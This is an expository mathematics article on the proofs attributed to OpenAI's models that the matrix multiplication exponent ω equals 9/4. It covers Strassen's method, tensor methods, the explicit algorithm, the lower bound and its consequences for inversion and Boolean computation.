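# What ω = 9/4 settles in linear algebra and fine-grained complexity

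## The exponent ω and the proof that it equals 9/4

The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, measures how quickly the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two square matrices grows with their size. It is the smallest number such that, for every ε above 0, n^(ω+ε) operations are enough to multiply two n by n matrices once n is large. The method taught in schools computes each of the n² entries of the product as a sum of n terms. That takes n³ multiplications, so ω is at most 3. Any method has to produce n² entries, so ω is at least 2. In October and November 2026 the AI company OpenAI released two proofs, both largely the work of its models, that together show that ω is exactly 9/4.

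Matrix multiplication can be used to invert matrices, solve linear systems, compute distances in graphs and detect triangles, and hundreds of theorems state the running times of such methods in terms of ω. For more than fifty years, ω was an unknown number between 2 and the best proven upper bound, and many researchers expected it to be 2. The significance of each theorem after substituting 9/4 for ω depends on what kind of algorithm OpenAI's proof covers and on whether the theorem uses ω in a running time or as an assumption.

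### Seven products instead of eight

Here, an algorithm is an arithmetic circuit, meaning a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and possibly divisions that computes its outputs as formal expressions in the inputs. The matrix entries are variables, and the outputs must equal the entries of the product as polynomials, for all inputs at once. A circuit cannot compare two numbers or look up a value in a table, so a lower bound for circuits may not apply to programs that do.

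Volker Strassen found in 1969 that the school method is not the best circuit. For two 2 by 2 matrices, with entries a₁₁ to a₂₂ and b₁₁ to b₂₂, the school method uses eight multiplications. Strassen used seven:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The four entries of the product are then m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ and m₃ + m₅ in the top row, and m₂ + m₄ and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ in the bottom row. The top right entry is the quickest to check, since the two middle terms cancel in m₃ + m₅ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

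These formulas do not require the factors to commute, so the entries may themselves be matrices. Cutting two n by n matrices into four blocks each reduces their product to seven multiplications of half-size blocks, instead of eight. Each of those seven can be computed the same way, and so on down to single numbers, for a total of 7^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ 7) multiplications. The additions do not change the exponent, so ω < 2.808. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) starts with this result and goes on to faster methods.

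Strassen's method is a bilinear algorithm. Each of its multiplications has a linear combination of entries of A on the left and one of entries of B on the right, and each output is a linear combination of the products. To count products in general, mathematicians describe matrix multiplication by a tensor, a three-dimensional array of coefficients with one cell for each triple of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the result. The tensor of n by n matrix multiplication is written ⟨n,n,n⟩. The rank of a tensor is the least number of products with which a bilinear algorithm can compute it. Because Strassen's method uses seven products, ⟨2,2,2⟩ has rank at most 7.

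Block multiplication of matrices corresponds to the Kronecker product of tensors, and the N-th Kronecker power of ⟨2,2,2⟩ is the tensor for multiplying matrices of side 2^N. The asymptotic rank of a tensor is the limit, as N grows, of the N-th root of the rank of its N-th power. As Li (2026) recalls in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, ω is the base-2 logarithm of the asymptotic rank of ⟨2,2,2⟩. Strassen's identity shows that this asymptotic rank is at most 7. Since ω = 9/4, it equals 2^(9/4), about 4.76, so asymptotically each doubling of the side multiplies the number of arithmetic operations by less than five.

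Between 1969 and 2026 the upper bound on ω fell from 2.81 to 2.371177, mostly in the first two decades. Bini, Capovani, Romani and Lotti showed in 1979 that identities with a vanishing error work as well as exact ones for bounding ω. Schönhage then showed how to derive a bound from an identity that computes several independent matrix products at once. Strassen's laser method of 1987 extracted such products from tensors in which they overlap, giving a bound of 2.479. Coppersmith and Winograd refined the method to bring the bound below 2.376 in 1990. Every later record until 2026 came from closer analysis of the same family of tensors, and Li notes that more than three decades of this work changed only the third decimal place. The bound was 2.371339 in 2025 and 2.371177 in August 2026. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall had explained the slow progress in 2015 by proving that a broad generalization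 of the laser method, applied to those tensors, could never give a bound below 2.3078.

### The upper bound of October 2026

OpenAI got past that barrier by using different tensors and taking them apart differently. In *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, Zhou (2026) dates the bound ω < 2.258 to September 2026 and ω ≤ 9/4 to October, both over the complex numbers.

The new starting point was polynomial multiplication. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) explain why it is such a good choice. Multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes only a+b−1 products, because one can evaluate both polynomials at a+b−1 points, multiply the values and interpolate. At the other extreme, multiplying a constant by a polynomial with b coefficients is the same as multiplying a number by a row of b numbers,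 which is the simplest rectangular matrix product. One family of tensors therefore includes both tensors that need few multiplications and the building blocks of matrix multiplication.

The other novelty concerns matrix products that share one of their three index sets. The shared indices can serve as rows in one product and columns in another, and then the products do not fit together into a larger one. The laser method avoided this conflict by giving up much of the structure. Li isolates OpenAI's remedy as an "untwisting lemma": if q copies of a tensor share one index set, however mismatched, they are asymptotically worth as much as one larger tensor in which the copies do fit together. Li applies the lemma once to the tensor that Strassen used in 1987 to get a bound of 2.479 on ω, and the bound drops to 2.322.

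OpenAI's October argument shows that fast algorithms exist but does not construct one. Pass (2026) gave an explicit algorithm at the end of that month in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, and its core is elementary enough to follow in full.

Take a polynomial A with a coefficients, and c+1 polynomials P_1, …, P_(c+1) with b coefficients each. The task is to find all the products A·P_j. Multiplying A by each P_j in turn takes c+1 polynomial multiplications. Pass instead forms the c differences

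E_j = P_j − z·P_(j+1), for j from 1 to c,

multiplies A by each of them, and adds up the results with shifts:

A·E_1 + z·A·E_2 + … + z^(c−1)·A·E_c = A·P_1 − z^c·A·P_(c+1).

The sum telescopes because every product in the middle occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If c is at least a+b−1, the two remaining products occupy separate positions, so the first a+b−1 coefficients of the sum are those of A·P_1. Subtracting A·E_1 from A·P_1 leaves z·A·P_2, A·E_2 then gives A·P_3 in the same way, and so on. This produces c+1 products from c multiplications, but it does not yet save anything, because each E_j has one more coefficient than the P_j it came from, and the extra length cancels the gain.

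The saving comes from the empty space in the sum. When c is at least a+2b−1, at least b positions between A·P_1 and z^c·A·P_(c+1) hold nothing but zeros. Pass uses them for one more product. Let Q be a further polynomial with a+b−1 coefficients q_0, q_1, and so on. Add the term ε·z^b·q_(j−1) to each E_j, where ε is a formal parameter (q counts as zero beyond its last coefficient). The E_j become no longer than before, and the telescoping sum becomes

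A·P_1 − z^c·A·P_(c+1) + ε·z^b·A·Q.

The middle b coefficients of A·Q land exactly in the gap, where dividing by ε recovers them. The outer coefficients of A·Q overlap the two end products, but they carry a factor ε and vanish as ε goes to zero. A standard technique due to Bini then removes ε without affecting the exponent. So c multiplications give c+2 outputs, namely c+1 complete products and the middle part of one more.

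For example, let a = b = 2 and c = 5. Then there are six polynomials with two coefficients each and a Q with three. Pass's recipe multiplies A by five polynomials with three coefficients each. In the sum, A·P_1 fills positions 0 to 2 and A·P_6 fills positions 5 to 7, which leaves positions 3 and 4 for the two middle coefficients of A·Q. Five multiplications thus produce seven outputs. The encoding is also tight, since the original right-hand polynomials have 6×2 + 3 = 15 coefficients and the five encoded ones have 5×3 = 15.

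To extend this to matrices, Pass repeats the packing in 2d separate variables, so the gain of (c+2)/c per variable becomes ((c+2)/c)^(2d) in total. An interpolation step then frees the products from their common left factor A. Finally, Pass combines three versions of the construction, with the roles of the left input, the right input and the output exchanged, so that the number of rows, the number of columns and the inner dimension all shrink together. This makes the polynomials longer. One round consists of two such steps, and it divides each matrix dimension by about (1+2/c)^(4d) and multiplies the polynomial length by about 1+3/(c−1). After k rounds the matrices have shrunk to single numbers, leaving a product of polynomials of length L in 6d variables, which takes on the order of L^(6d) multiplications.

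The exponent now follows by division. A matrix of side (1+2/c)^(4dk) costs about (1+3/(c−1))^(6dk) multiplications, and the ratio of the logarithms is

(3/2) · log(1+3/(c−1)) / log(1+2/c).

With enough variables and rounds, any exponent above this number can be achieved. For c = 2 the formula gives 3, no better than the school method. For c = 10 it gives 2.367, already below the record of August 2026. It gives 2.261 for c = 100 and about 2.251 for c = 1,000. As c grows, both quantities added to 1 inside the logarithms become small. Since log(1+x) is close to x for small x, the quotient of the logarithms tends to (3/c)/(2/c) = 3/2, and the whole expression tends to 3/2 · 3/2 = 9/4. Pass's theorem is that, for every γ > 0, an explicit recursive algorithm multiplies two n by n integer matrices with O(n^(9/4+γ)) integer operations.

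Others reproved the bound within weeks. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, also gives an algorithm. Amanov and colleagues extended the bound from the complex numbers to every field, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, did so with a different tool. Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of OpenAI's ingredients can give a bound below 9/4. As of October, this limit applied only to that method, just as earlier barriers had applied only to the laser method and had recently been avoided by a new one.

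### The lower bound of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page paper with the theorem that ω = 9/4 over every field. Hardly anyone had expected such a result. Lower bounds for matrix multiplication had barely advanced beyond the trivial n². The best known, such as Markus Bläser's, showed that at least about 2.5n² products are needed, and a constant factor has no effect on the exponent. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never thought a proof of ω > 2 would be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in complexity theory.

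The number 9/4 has a geometric origin in a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s. A spectral point is a rule that assigns a nonnegative number to every tensor. It must be additive under direct sums, multiplicative under Kronecker products, and never increase when linear maps are applied to a tensor's inputs and outputs. It must also assign r to the tensor of r separate scalar multiplications. By Strassen's duality theorem, restated in *The Asymptotic Rank of the Five-Cycle Tensor* (Anand, 2026), the asymptotic rank of a tensor equals the largest number that any spectral point assigns to it. Proving an upper bound on ω therefore means bounding the value of every spectral point on the matrix multiplication tensor, while a lower bound needs only one spectral point with a high value there.

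The matrix multiplication tensor can be drawn as a triangle with corners for A, B and the output. Each pair of corners shares one index: A and B share the index that the multiplication sums over, A and the output share the row index, and B and the output share the column index. Each shared index is a wire between two corners. For a given spectral point, the length of a wire is the base-2 logarithm of the number that the point assigns to the wire when it carries one bit. These lengths satisfy the triangle inequality, because joining a wire from corner 1 to corner 2 with a wire from 2 to 3 makes a wire from 1 to 3. The exponent ω is the largest total length of the three wires over all spectral points.

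Anand quotes a constraint, proved by Zhou for every spectral point, that limits the total. For any nonnegative weights on the corners, multiply each wire's value by the weights at its two ends, and four times the sum of these products is at most the square of the sum of the weights. When all three weights are 1, four times the total value is at most 3² = 9, so the total is at most 9/4, the same as the October bound.

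The opposite direction requires values that reach this limit. They come from a tripod, which has three arms of length 1 that meet at a point, with the corners of the triangle at the tips. Any two tips are 2 apart, so the three distances sum to 6. These distances must be rescaled because a spectral point must assign value 1 to a bit that all three corners share. Zhou reports from OpenAI's work that such a bit has value 8/3 on the tripod. Dividing by it gives 6/(8/3) = 9/4, or 3/4 for each wire.

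The tripod accounts for the figure 9/4 but does not prove it, because the values assigned to wires must also extend to consistent values for all tensors. Most of the difficulty lies in proving this extension. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines how OpenAI's paper establishes it. The paper argues by contradiction and uses a problem with no obvious link to matrices, deciding whether the words in a list are all different.

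A tensor network is a collection of small tensors joined by shared indices, and one evaluates it by summing over those indices. In the networks used here, each node touches at most three bits. Such a network can test whether the words in a list are distinct, for example by imitating a sorting procedure, which places equal words next to each other. OpenAI shows that if an algorithm multiplied matrices with an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to compress a distinctness network repeatedly. The geometry of the tripod makes 9/4 the critical exponent for this compression.

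In any such network, the work per input bit is at least a fixed positive power of the word length, even when the network tests many lists at once and shares computation between them. Repeated compression would reduce the work below this separate lower bound, so the supposed algorithm does not exist, and ω is at least 9/4.

*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) carried the bound on distinctness networks over to ordinary Boolean circuits. A list of 2^w words with 2w bits each has N = 2w·2^w input bits in total. For large w, a circuit of two-input gates that tests such a list for distinctness needs at least on the order of N·(log N)^η gates, for some fixed η > 0. The proof does not give the value of η.

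### What the computer has checked

OpenAI also wrote the exponent theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Maier's description of the file, the theorem covers straight-line programs, which are arithmetic circuits written as lists of instructions. These programs are built from constants, inputs, additions, subtractions and multiplications, and each operation counts as one unit. Each output must equal the corresponding entry of the matrix product as an exact polynomial identity. The exponent is the infimum of the growth rates that such programs achieve, and the theorem is that it equals 9/4 over every field. The file also contains the corresponding statements for rectangular matrices.

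Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from its source on 5 December 2026. The proof has 592 modules and 257,771 lines, and two independent checking programs accepted all of it. It uses only Lean's standard axioms and includes a proof of the bound on distinctness networks, for which OpenAI's written paper refers to companion manuscripts.

Unlike the paper, the Lean statement does not allow division or give a bound for each particular matrix size. Leaving out division does not change the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from such circuits over infinite fields, and a circuit over a finite field is also a circuit over any infinite field that contains it, where the lower bound also holds.

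### The bound for a given n

An exponent describes growth as n tends to infinity and gives no bound for any particular n. Maier reports that OpenAI's paper also gives a bound for every n ≥ 2. Any circuit that computes the matrix product needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, not counting additions and multiplications by constants.

This bound follows from the exponent and two textbook facts. Suppose a bilinear algorithm multiplies n × n matrices with r products. Applying it recursively to blocks, as Strassen did with his seven products for 2 × 2 matrices, gives ω ≤ log r / log n. Since ω = 9/4, r must be at least n^(9/4) for every n, not only for large n. A general circuit may also multiply expressions that mix entries of A with entries of B. But if u and u′ are combinations of entries of A, and v and v′ are combinations of entries of B, then the product (u+v)(u′+v′) contributes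 only u·v′ + v·u′ to the answer, which is two bilinear products. Mixing therefore saves at most a factor of 2, which gives the ½ in the bound.

The paper's bound exceeds the trivial n² only when the matrix dimension n is above 16, and it exceeds Bläser's older bound only when n is above 625.

| n | n² | about 2.5n² (Bläser) | n^(9/4)/2 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 256 | 640 | 256 |
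| 625 | 390,625 | 977,000 | 977,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 250 million | 500 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹³ |

Even for matrices with a million rows, then, the new minimum is only about six times the old one, because a fourth root grows slowly. The theorem matters because it shows that no algorithm can lower the exponent from 9/4 to 2.

The upper bound is even less useful in practice. Quanta Magazine (2022) wrote that the record algorithms of that time beat methods like Strassen's only on absurdly large matrices, and Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", the field's word for one whose hidden constants are enormous. This is because the recursion saves nothing until the matrix is at least as large as one block identity, and getting closer to 9/4 requires an identity with more variables and rounds. At n = 100,000, already a very large dense matrix, n^2.807 is about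 600 times n^2.25, so an algorithm with exponent 9/4 would beat Strassen's at that size only if its constant were less than about 600 times as large.

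## How to tell whether the bound applies to a given algorithm

The equation ω = 9/4 combines an upper bound, given by an algorithm, with a lower bound, given by an impossibility proof, and the two apply in different settings. The algorithm uses only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so it works for matrices over the integers or a finite field and, with one extra step, for Boolean matrices. The impossibility proof covers arithmetic circuits that compute the matrix product as a formal identity, but not programs that also read and rearrange the bits of their inputs. A problem can therefore inherit the upper bound from matrix multiplication without the lower bound.

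### Where the upper bound applies

The upper bound of 9/4 holds over every field, including the field with two elements. Doğan and colleagues define the exponent separately for each field because the definition doesn't guarantee that all fields share one. Bill Gasarch also mentioned that the exponent might depend on the field in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). Pass's recursion rests on a finite identity with rational coefficients, and one can reduce such an identity modulo a prime only if the prime divides none of the denominators. Later proofs established the bound for every field, without this exception.

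Gasarch also cautions that there may be no best algorithm. If one algorithm took n^2.1 operations, the next n^2.01, the next n^2.001 and so on, none of them would reach n². Similarly, Pass's algorithms come arbitrarily close to the exponent 9/4, but there may be no algorithm that takes only O(n^(9/4)) operations.

Boolean matrices need an extra step because Strassen's formulas and the later ones use subtraction, and the Boolean product adds with OR, which has no inverse. We therefore treat the entries 0 and 1 as integers. Entry (i,j) of the ordinary product AB is then the number of positions k at which a_ik and b_kj are both 1. The Boolean product has a 1 exactly where this number is positive, so one integer product and n² comparisons with zero are enough.

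For example, let A have the rows (1,1) and (0,1), and let B have the rows (1,0) and (1,1). Strassen's formulas give m₁ = 4, m₄ = 0, m₅ = 2 and m₇ = 0, so the top left entry is 4 + 0 − 2 + 0 = 2. The integer product has the rows (2,1) and (1,1). All four entries are positive, so every entry of the Boolean product is 1. Arithmetic modulo 2 would have turned the 2 into a 0 and made the top left entry of the Boolean product wrong.

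A larger modulus avoids this error and keeps the numbers small. The counts lie between 0 and n, so a program can recover them exactly by computing modulo a prime p > n that divides none of the denominators. Every intermediate number then has about log₂ n bits and fits into a constant number of machine words. A word RAM therefore computes Boolean products in O(n^(9/4+γ)) time for every γ > 0. For integer matrices with b-bit entries, a modulus of about 2b + log₂ n bits is enough. The number of operations stays the same, and each takes slightly more than linear time in the length of the modulus.

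### What the lower bound covers

The lower bound is proved for circuits, and most programs are not circuits because they compare numbers and use the results to choose their next step. For real matrices, however, comparisons alone do not let a program beat the bound.

Suppose a program computes AB using only arithmetic and comparisons, and always stops within T steps. There are finitely many possible sequences of comparison results, and each occurs on some set of inputs. These sets cover the input space, so at least one has positive volume. On that set, the program carries out one fixed list of arithmetic operations, which is a circuit. The circuit's outputs agree with the entries of AB there, and two rational functions that agree on a set of positive volume are identical. The circuit therefore computes the formal product, so T is at least n^(9/4)/2.

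The lower-bound argument fails for programs that can extract digits from a number. The inner product of (1,2) and (5,7) is 1·5 + 2·7 = 19. If we write the first vector as 1 + 2·100 = 201 and the second, in reverse order, as 7 + 5·100 = 507, then 201 × 507 = 101,907, and the middle pair of digits is 19, so one multiplication has replaced two. With enough digits, a single multiplication of two large integers gives all n² entries of a matrix product. This does not contradict the lower bound, because a circuit has no operation for extracting the middle digits.

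The trick also saves no time if one counts bits. The product of those huge integers has about 2n³ blocks of digits, so writing it down takes longer than the school method. A count of integer operations therefore means little unless the size of the integers is limited, as on a word RAM, where a word holds only on the order of log n bits.

Even with that limit, programs for Boolean matrices can save time by handling about log n bits at once. The "Four Russians" method of 1970 divides the rows of B into groups of log₂ n rows. For each group, it builds a table of the ORs of all n subsets of its rows. To process a row of A, the program uses the corresponding log₂ n bits as an address in each group's table and ORs the entry it finds there into the output row. Each n-bit row fits into about n/log n words, so each group takes about n²/log n steps. There are n/log n groups, for a total of about n³/log²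 n steps.

*Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in n³/2^Ω(√log n) Time* (2026) increases the saving from log² n to a factor that grows faster than every power of log n. Both savings are smaller than any fixed power of n, so these algorithms are far slower than n^(9/4). But table lookups do not compute a formal identity, so the November theorem does not limit how fast such methods can be. For Boolean products on a word RAM, the only general lower bound is the time needed to read the input and write the output. The exponent for these products is between 2 and 9/4.

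### Divisions

The lower bound also holds for circuits that divide, which matters for inversion and determinants, because Strassen's 1973 method can remove the divisions. The method starts by choosing input values at which no divisor in the circuit is zero. Around that point, every intermediate result expands into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. The entries of AB have degree 2, so we can discard everything beyond the quadratic part.

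Suppose the circuit divides g = g₀ + g₁ + g₂ by h = h₀ + h₁ + h₂, where the index gives the degree. The parts of the quotient q are

- q₀ = g₀/h₀
- q₁ = (g₁ − q₀h₁)/h₀
- q₂ = (g₂ − q₀h₂ − q₁h₁)/h₀

The constants g₀, h₀ and q₀ do not depend on the inputs, so one can compute them in advance. Each division then requires only one multiplication of two expressions that contain variables, namely q₁h₁. A multiplication of g by h also requires only one, g₁h₁. If we do not count multiplications by constants, removing the divisions from a circuit for AB therefore does not increase the total number of multiplications and divisions.

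The method needs a starting point at which all divisors are nonzero. For example, the expression 1/(1/x − 1/(x+1)) equals x(x+1), but over the field with two elements, x = 0 makes the first divisor zero and x = 1 makes the second one zero, so no starting point works. An infinite field always has one. A field that is too small can be enlarged, and in this example the field with four elements is large enough.

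The number of operations also depends on the degree of the output. For degree d, the method has to keep d+1 parts of every intermediate result, and multiplying two such expansions in the straightforward way takes on the order of d² operations. This is a constant for a matrix product, but the determinant of an n by n matrix has degree n, so the same method could raise the exponent there.

### Small finite fields

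Over an infinite field, a circuit without divisions that gives the right values on all inputs must also compute the right polynomials. This is false over small finite fields. Zhou gives the example of x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂, different polynomials that have the same value whenever x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1. A circuit for matrices over the two-element field could use such coincidences, and the lower bound covers it only if its outputs are correct as polynomials.

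Proving a bound for correct values would be much harder. Addition and multiplication modulo 2 are the logical operations XOR and AND, so these circuits are as powerful as general Boolean circuits. With N = 2n² input bits, a lower bound of n^(9/4) would be on the order of N^(9/8). Zhou lists an N^(1+ε) lower bound for Boolean circuits solving some explicit yes/no problem in NP as an open target.

Bilinear algorithms are an exception. Each term in their outputs contains one entry of A and one entry of B, so no entry is squared. Two such sums that agree on all 0/1 matrices must have the same terms. A Strassen-like algorithm over the two-element field therefore needs at least n^(9/4) products even if it only has to output correct values.

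### Rounding and random choices

Approximate algorithms come in two kinds. In the first, bilinear algorithms for some fixed n can approximate the matrix product to any accuracy using the same number of products, r. Bini's technique makes these algorithms exact without raising the exponent, so r is again at least n^(9/4).

A floating-point program, by contrast, only has to produce a fixed number of correct digits and rounds after each operation. Rounding is not a circuit operation, so the November theorem gives no lower bound for such programs. The upper bound still applies, because the problem can be reduced to multiplying integer matrices. If all entries lie between −1 and 1, one can truncate them after b binary digits, multiply them by 2^b and compute the product of the resulting integer matrices exactly. Each of the n terms in an entry of AB is then off by at most 2·2^(−b), and the entry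 by at most 2n·2^(−b). For n = 1,000, b = 31 keeps the error below one millionth.

The bound also applies to randomized circuits over the real numbers. Suppose a randomized circuit is correct with probability at least 2/3 on every input. By averaging, some fixed outcome of its random choices gives a circuit that is correct on at least two thirds of the unit cube of inputs. That set has positive volume, so the circuit computes the formal product. This argument does not work over the two-element field, where even a circuit that is correct on every input may not compute the formal product.

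Checking a matrix product is easier than computing one. Freivalds's 1977 method tests whether C = AB by picking a random vector x of zeros and ones and comparing A(Bx) with Cx. This takes about 3n² multiplications. A wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2, and repeating the test makes that probability as small as desired. The lower bound of n^(9/4) does not apply because the method never computes AB.

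### The Boolean circuit bound inside the November proof

One part of OpenAI's argument does apply to Boolean circuits. It is a lower bound on the size of tensor networks that test whether the words in a list of 2^w words, each 2w bits long, are all different. In Zhou's restatement, every such network over the two-element field with at most three bits per node has size greater than N·w^η for all sufficiently large w, where N = 2w·2^w is the length of the list in bits, η is a positive constant, and size counts both nodes and wires.

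A Boolean circuit is easy to turn into such a network. Each gate becomes a small table that contains a 1 where the output bit matches the two input bits and a 0 elsewhere. Further tables copy bits that several gates use, and a final one requires the output to be 1. For a given list, only one assignment of the internal bits is consistent with all the gates, so the sum over all assignments is 1 if the words are distinct and 0 otherwise. Go Check Yourself proved in Lean that a circuit with s gates becomes a network with at most N + 3s + 2 nodes. Combined with OpenAI's theorem, this gives

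s > (N·w^η − 3N)/4

for all sufficiently large w.

The value of η is unknown because the proof that it exists is by contradiction. If η were 0.1, the right-hand side would become positive only for w above 3^10 = 59,049, which means lists of more than 2^59,049 words. Still, the new bound eventually exceeds any constant number of gates per input bit. The earlier record for an explicit problem in P (the class of problems solvable in polynomial time), which Zhou gives as 4N − O(log N), is about four gates per input bit.

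Zhou credits Daniel Weis with writing down the consequence for Boolean circuits on 25 November, a day after OpenAI's release. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University also found it while reading the paper. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" but was confident that the bound is correct. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes New Scientist's account of Williams and Zamir's discovery and adds that OpenAI had not pointed out the result.

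This result cannot give a lower bound for Boolean matrix multiplication with an exponent above 2. Sorting circuits test a list of length N for distinctness with O(N log N) gates, so no lower bound for distinctness can exceed that order. Even if a circuit for Boolean products could, with no extra gates, test lists of length 2n², the number of bits in the two input matrices, the resulting bound would be at most on the order of n² log n. Ruling out exponent 2 would take a bound of n^(2+δ) for some fixed δ > 0, and log n grows more slowly than n^δ for every such δ.

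The bound does not carry over even to distinctness on a word RAM, which, unlike a circuit, can address buckets. Given 2^w words of 2w bits each, a program can sort them into 2^w buckets by their last w bits, then again by their first w bits, and finally compare neighbours. This takes O(2^w) steps, fewer than the number of input bits.

### The four-way test

The bounds ω ≤ 9/4 and ω ≥ 9/4 cover different cases, so substituting 9/4 for ω in a theorem does not always give an equally strong result. There are four possible outcomes: the exponent is exact, the result is only an upper bound, the lower bound is still conditional, or the theorem's assumption is false.

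The exponent in a running time is exact if matrix multiplication reduces back to the problem through an arithmetic circuit. For example, squaring a matrix has exponent exactly 9/4. Squaring is a special case of multiplication, so n^(9/4+ε) operations are enough. For the lower bound, let A and B be n by n matrices, and consider the 2n by 2n matrix with zero blocks on the diagonal, A at the top right and B at the bottom left. Its square has the blocks AB and BA on the diagonal, so a circuit that squares matrices of side 2n also multiplies matrices of side n, and therefore needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions.

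Without such a reduction, 9/4 is only an upper bound on the exponent. For example, a program can find which pairs of people in a social network have a friend in common by computing the Boolean square of the friendship matrix. This takes O(n^(9/4+ε)) time, but a word RAM program might be able to do it faster. The same is true of triangle detection.

A lower bound is still conditional if it rests on an unproved hypothesis about programs. For example, transitive closure is the problem of finding which vertices of a directed graph can be reached from which others. Two n × n Boolean matrices A and B can be encoded as a graph with three layers of n vertices. The graph has an edge from vertex i of the first layer to vertex k of the second if a_ik = 1, and from vertex k of the second to vertex j of the third if b_kj = 1. A path leads from i in the first layer to j in the third exactly when the Boolean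 product AB has a 1 in position (i,j). So if Boolean products need n^(ω−o(1)) time on a word RAM, transitive closure does too. We now know that ω is 9/4, but the hypothesis that Boolean products need this much time remains unproved.

The fourth outcome concerns theorems that assume ω = 2 or a conjecture that implies it, such as Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture. These theorems are still valid, but because their assumption is false, they no longer give any information about their conclusions. In some cases the proof also gives a bound for other values of ω. For instance, if ω = 2, repeated squaring computes the n-th power of an n by n matrix in n^(2+ε) operations. The method takes about 2 log₂ n matrix products whatever ω is, so with ω = 9/4 it takes n^(9/4+ε) operations.

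## Showing that inversion and determinants have exponent exactly 9/4

Inverting a matrix, factoring it into triangular matrices and computing its determinant all have exponent exactly 9/4. As with squaring, each proof needs a reduction to matrix multiplication for the upper bound and a reduction from it for the lower bound. For inversion, both reductions are block identities that one can check by hand. The lower bound for the determinant is less obvious, since the determinant is a single number and a matrix product has n² entries.

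### Inverting a matrix with block products

Cut an n by n matrix M into four half-size blocks, with A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row. If A is invertible, eliminating the first half of the unknowns turns D into S = D − CA⁻¹B, the Schur complement of A. If S is invertible too, the inverse of M has the blocks

- A⁻¹ + A⁻¹BS⁻¹CA⁻¹ at the top left
- −A⁻¹BS⁻¹ at the top right
- −S⁻¹CA⁻¹ at the bottom left
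- S⁻¹ at the bottom right

Holtz and Shomron (2009), in *Computational Complexity and Numerical Stability of Linear Problems*, count two half-size inversions and six half-size multiplications. One inverts A, then computes CA⁻¹, A⁻¹B and (CA⁻¹)B to obtain S. One then inverts S and computes (A⁻¹B)S⁻¹ and S⁻¹(CA⁻¹). The sixth product, (A⁻¹BS⁻¹)(CA⁻¹), completes the top left block.

Let P(n) be the cost of a product and T(n) the cost of an inversion. Apart from additions, which are of order n², we have

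T(n) ≤ 2·T(n/2) + 6·P(n/2).

Oliveira (2025), in *Matrix Multiplication & Exponent of Linear Algebra*, solves this kind of recurrence for a general ω by adding up the levels of the recursion. Suppose that P(n) grows like n^(9/4). A half-size product then takes 2^(−9/4), or about 0.21, times as many operations as a full-size one, so the six products at the first level take as many operations as 1.26 full-size products. Each further level has twice as many inversions of half the size, so it takes 2·2^(−9/4) ≈ 0.42 times as many operations as the level before. The total is 1.26/(1 − 0.42) ≈ 2.2 full-size products. Inversion therefore takes O(n^(9/4+ε)) operations for every ε > 0.

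This proves the upper bound for circuits, which only have to invert a matrix of variables. In such a matrix, A and S are invertible as formal expressions. For matrices of numbers, the recursion can fail even when the inverse exists. For example, the matrix with rows (0,1) and (1,0) is its own inverse, but its top left entry is 0. *Short Proofs for the Determinant Identities* (2011) states that a recursive circuit of this kind works exactly when the leading square blocks of every size are invertible.

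Over the real numbers, Holtz and Shomron avoid the problem by inverting MMᵀ, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M, and using M⁻¹ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹. This takes two more matrix products. If M is invertible, MMᵀ is positive definite, and so are its leading blocks and their Schur complements. For complex matrices, the conjugate transpose replaces Mᵀ. The method fails over finite fields because a sum of nonzero squares can be zero. Modulo 2, for example, the matrix with rows (1,1) and (0,1) is invertible, but the top left entry of MMᵀ is 1 + 1 = 0.

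### Bunch and Hopcroft's factorization

A method by Bunch and Hopcroft works over every field because it reorders columns when necessary. It writes a matrix as LUP, where L is lower triangular with ones on the diagonal, U is upper triangular and P permutes columns. The matrix may have m rows and n ≥ m columns, as long as its rows are linearly independent. The recursion has four steps:

1. Factor the top half of the rows as L₁U₁P₁, and write U₁ = (V | W), where V is square. V is triangular and invertible.
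2. Undo the permutation P₁ in the bottom half, and split the result in the same way into (C | D).
3. Compute CV⁻¹ and G = D − CV⁻¹W, which is what remains of the bottom half after elimination.
4. Factor G as L₂U₂P₂.

The factor L has L₁ and L₂ on the diagonal and CV⁻¹ at the bottom left. The factor U has V and U₂ on the diagonal. Its top right block is W with the columns reordered to match P₂. For the matrix with rows (0,1) and (1,0), the first step swaps the columns, and L and U are then both the identity.

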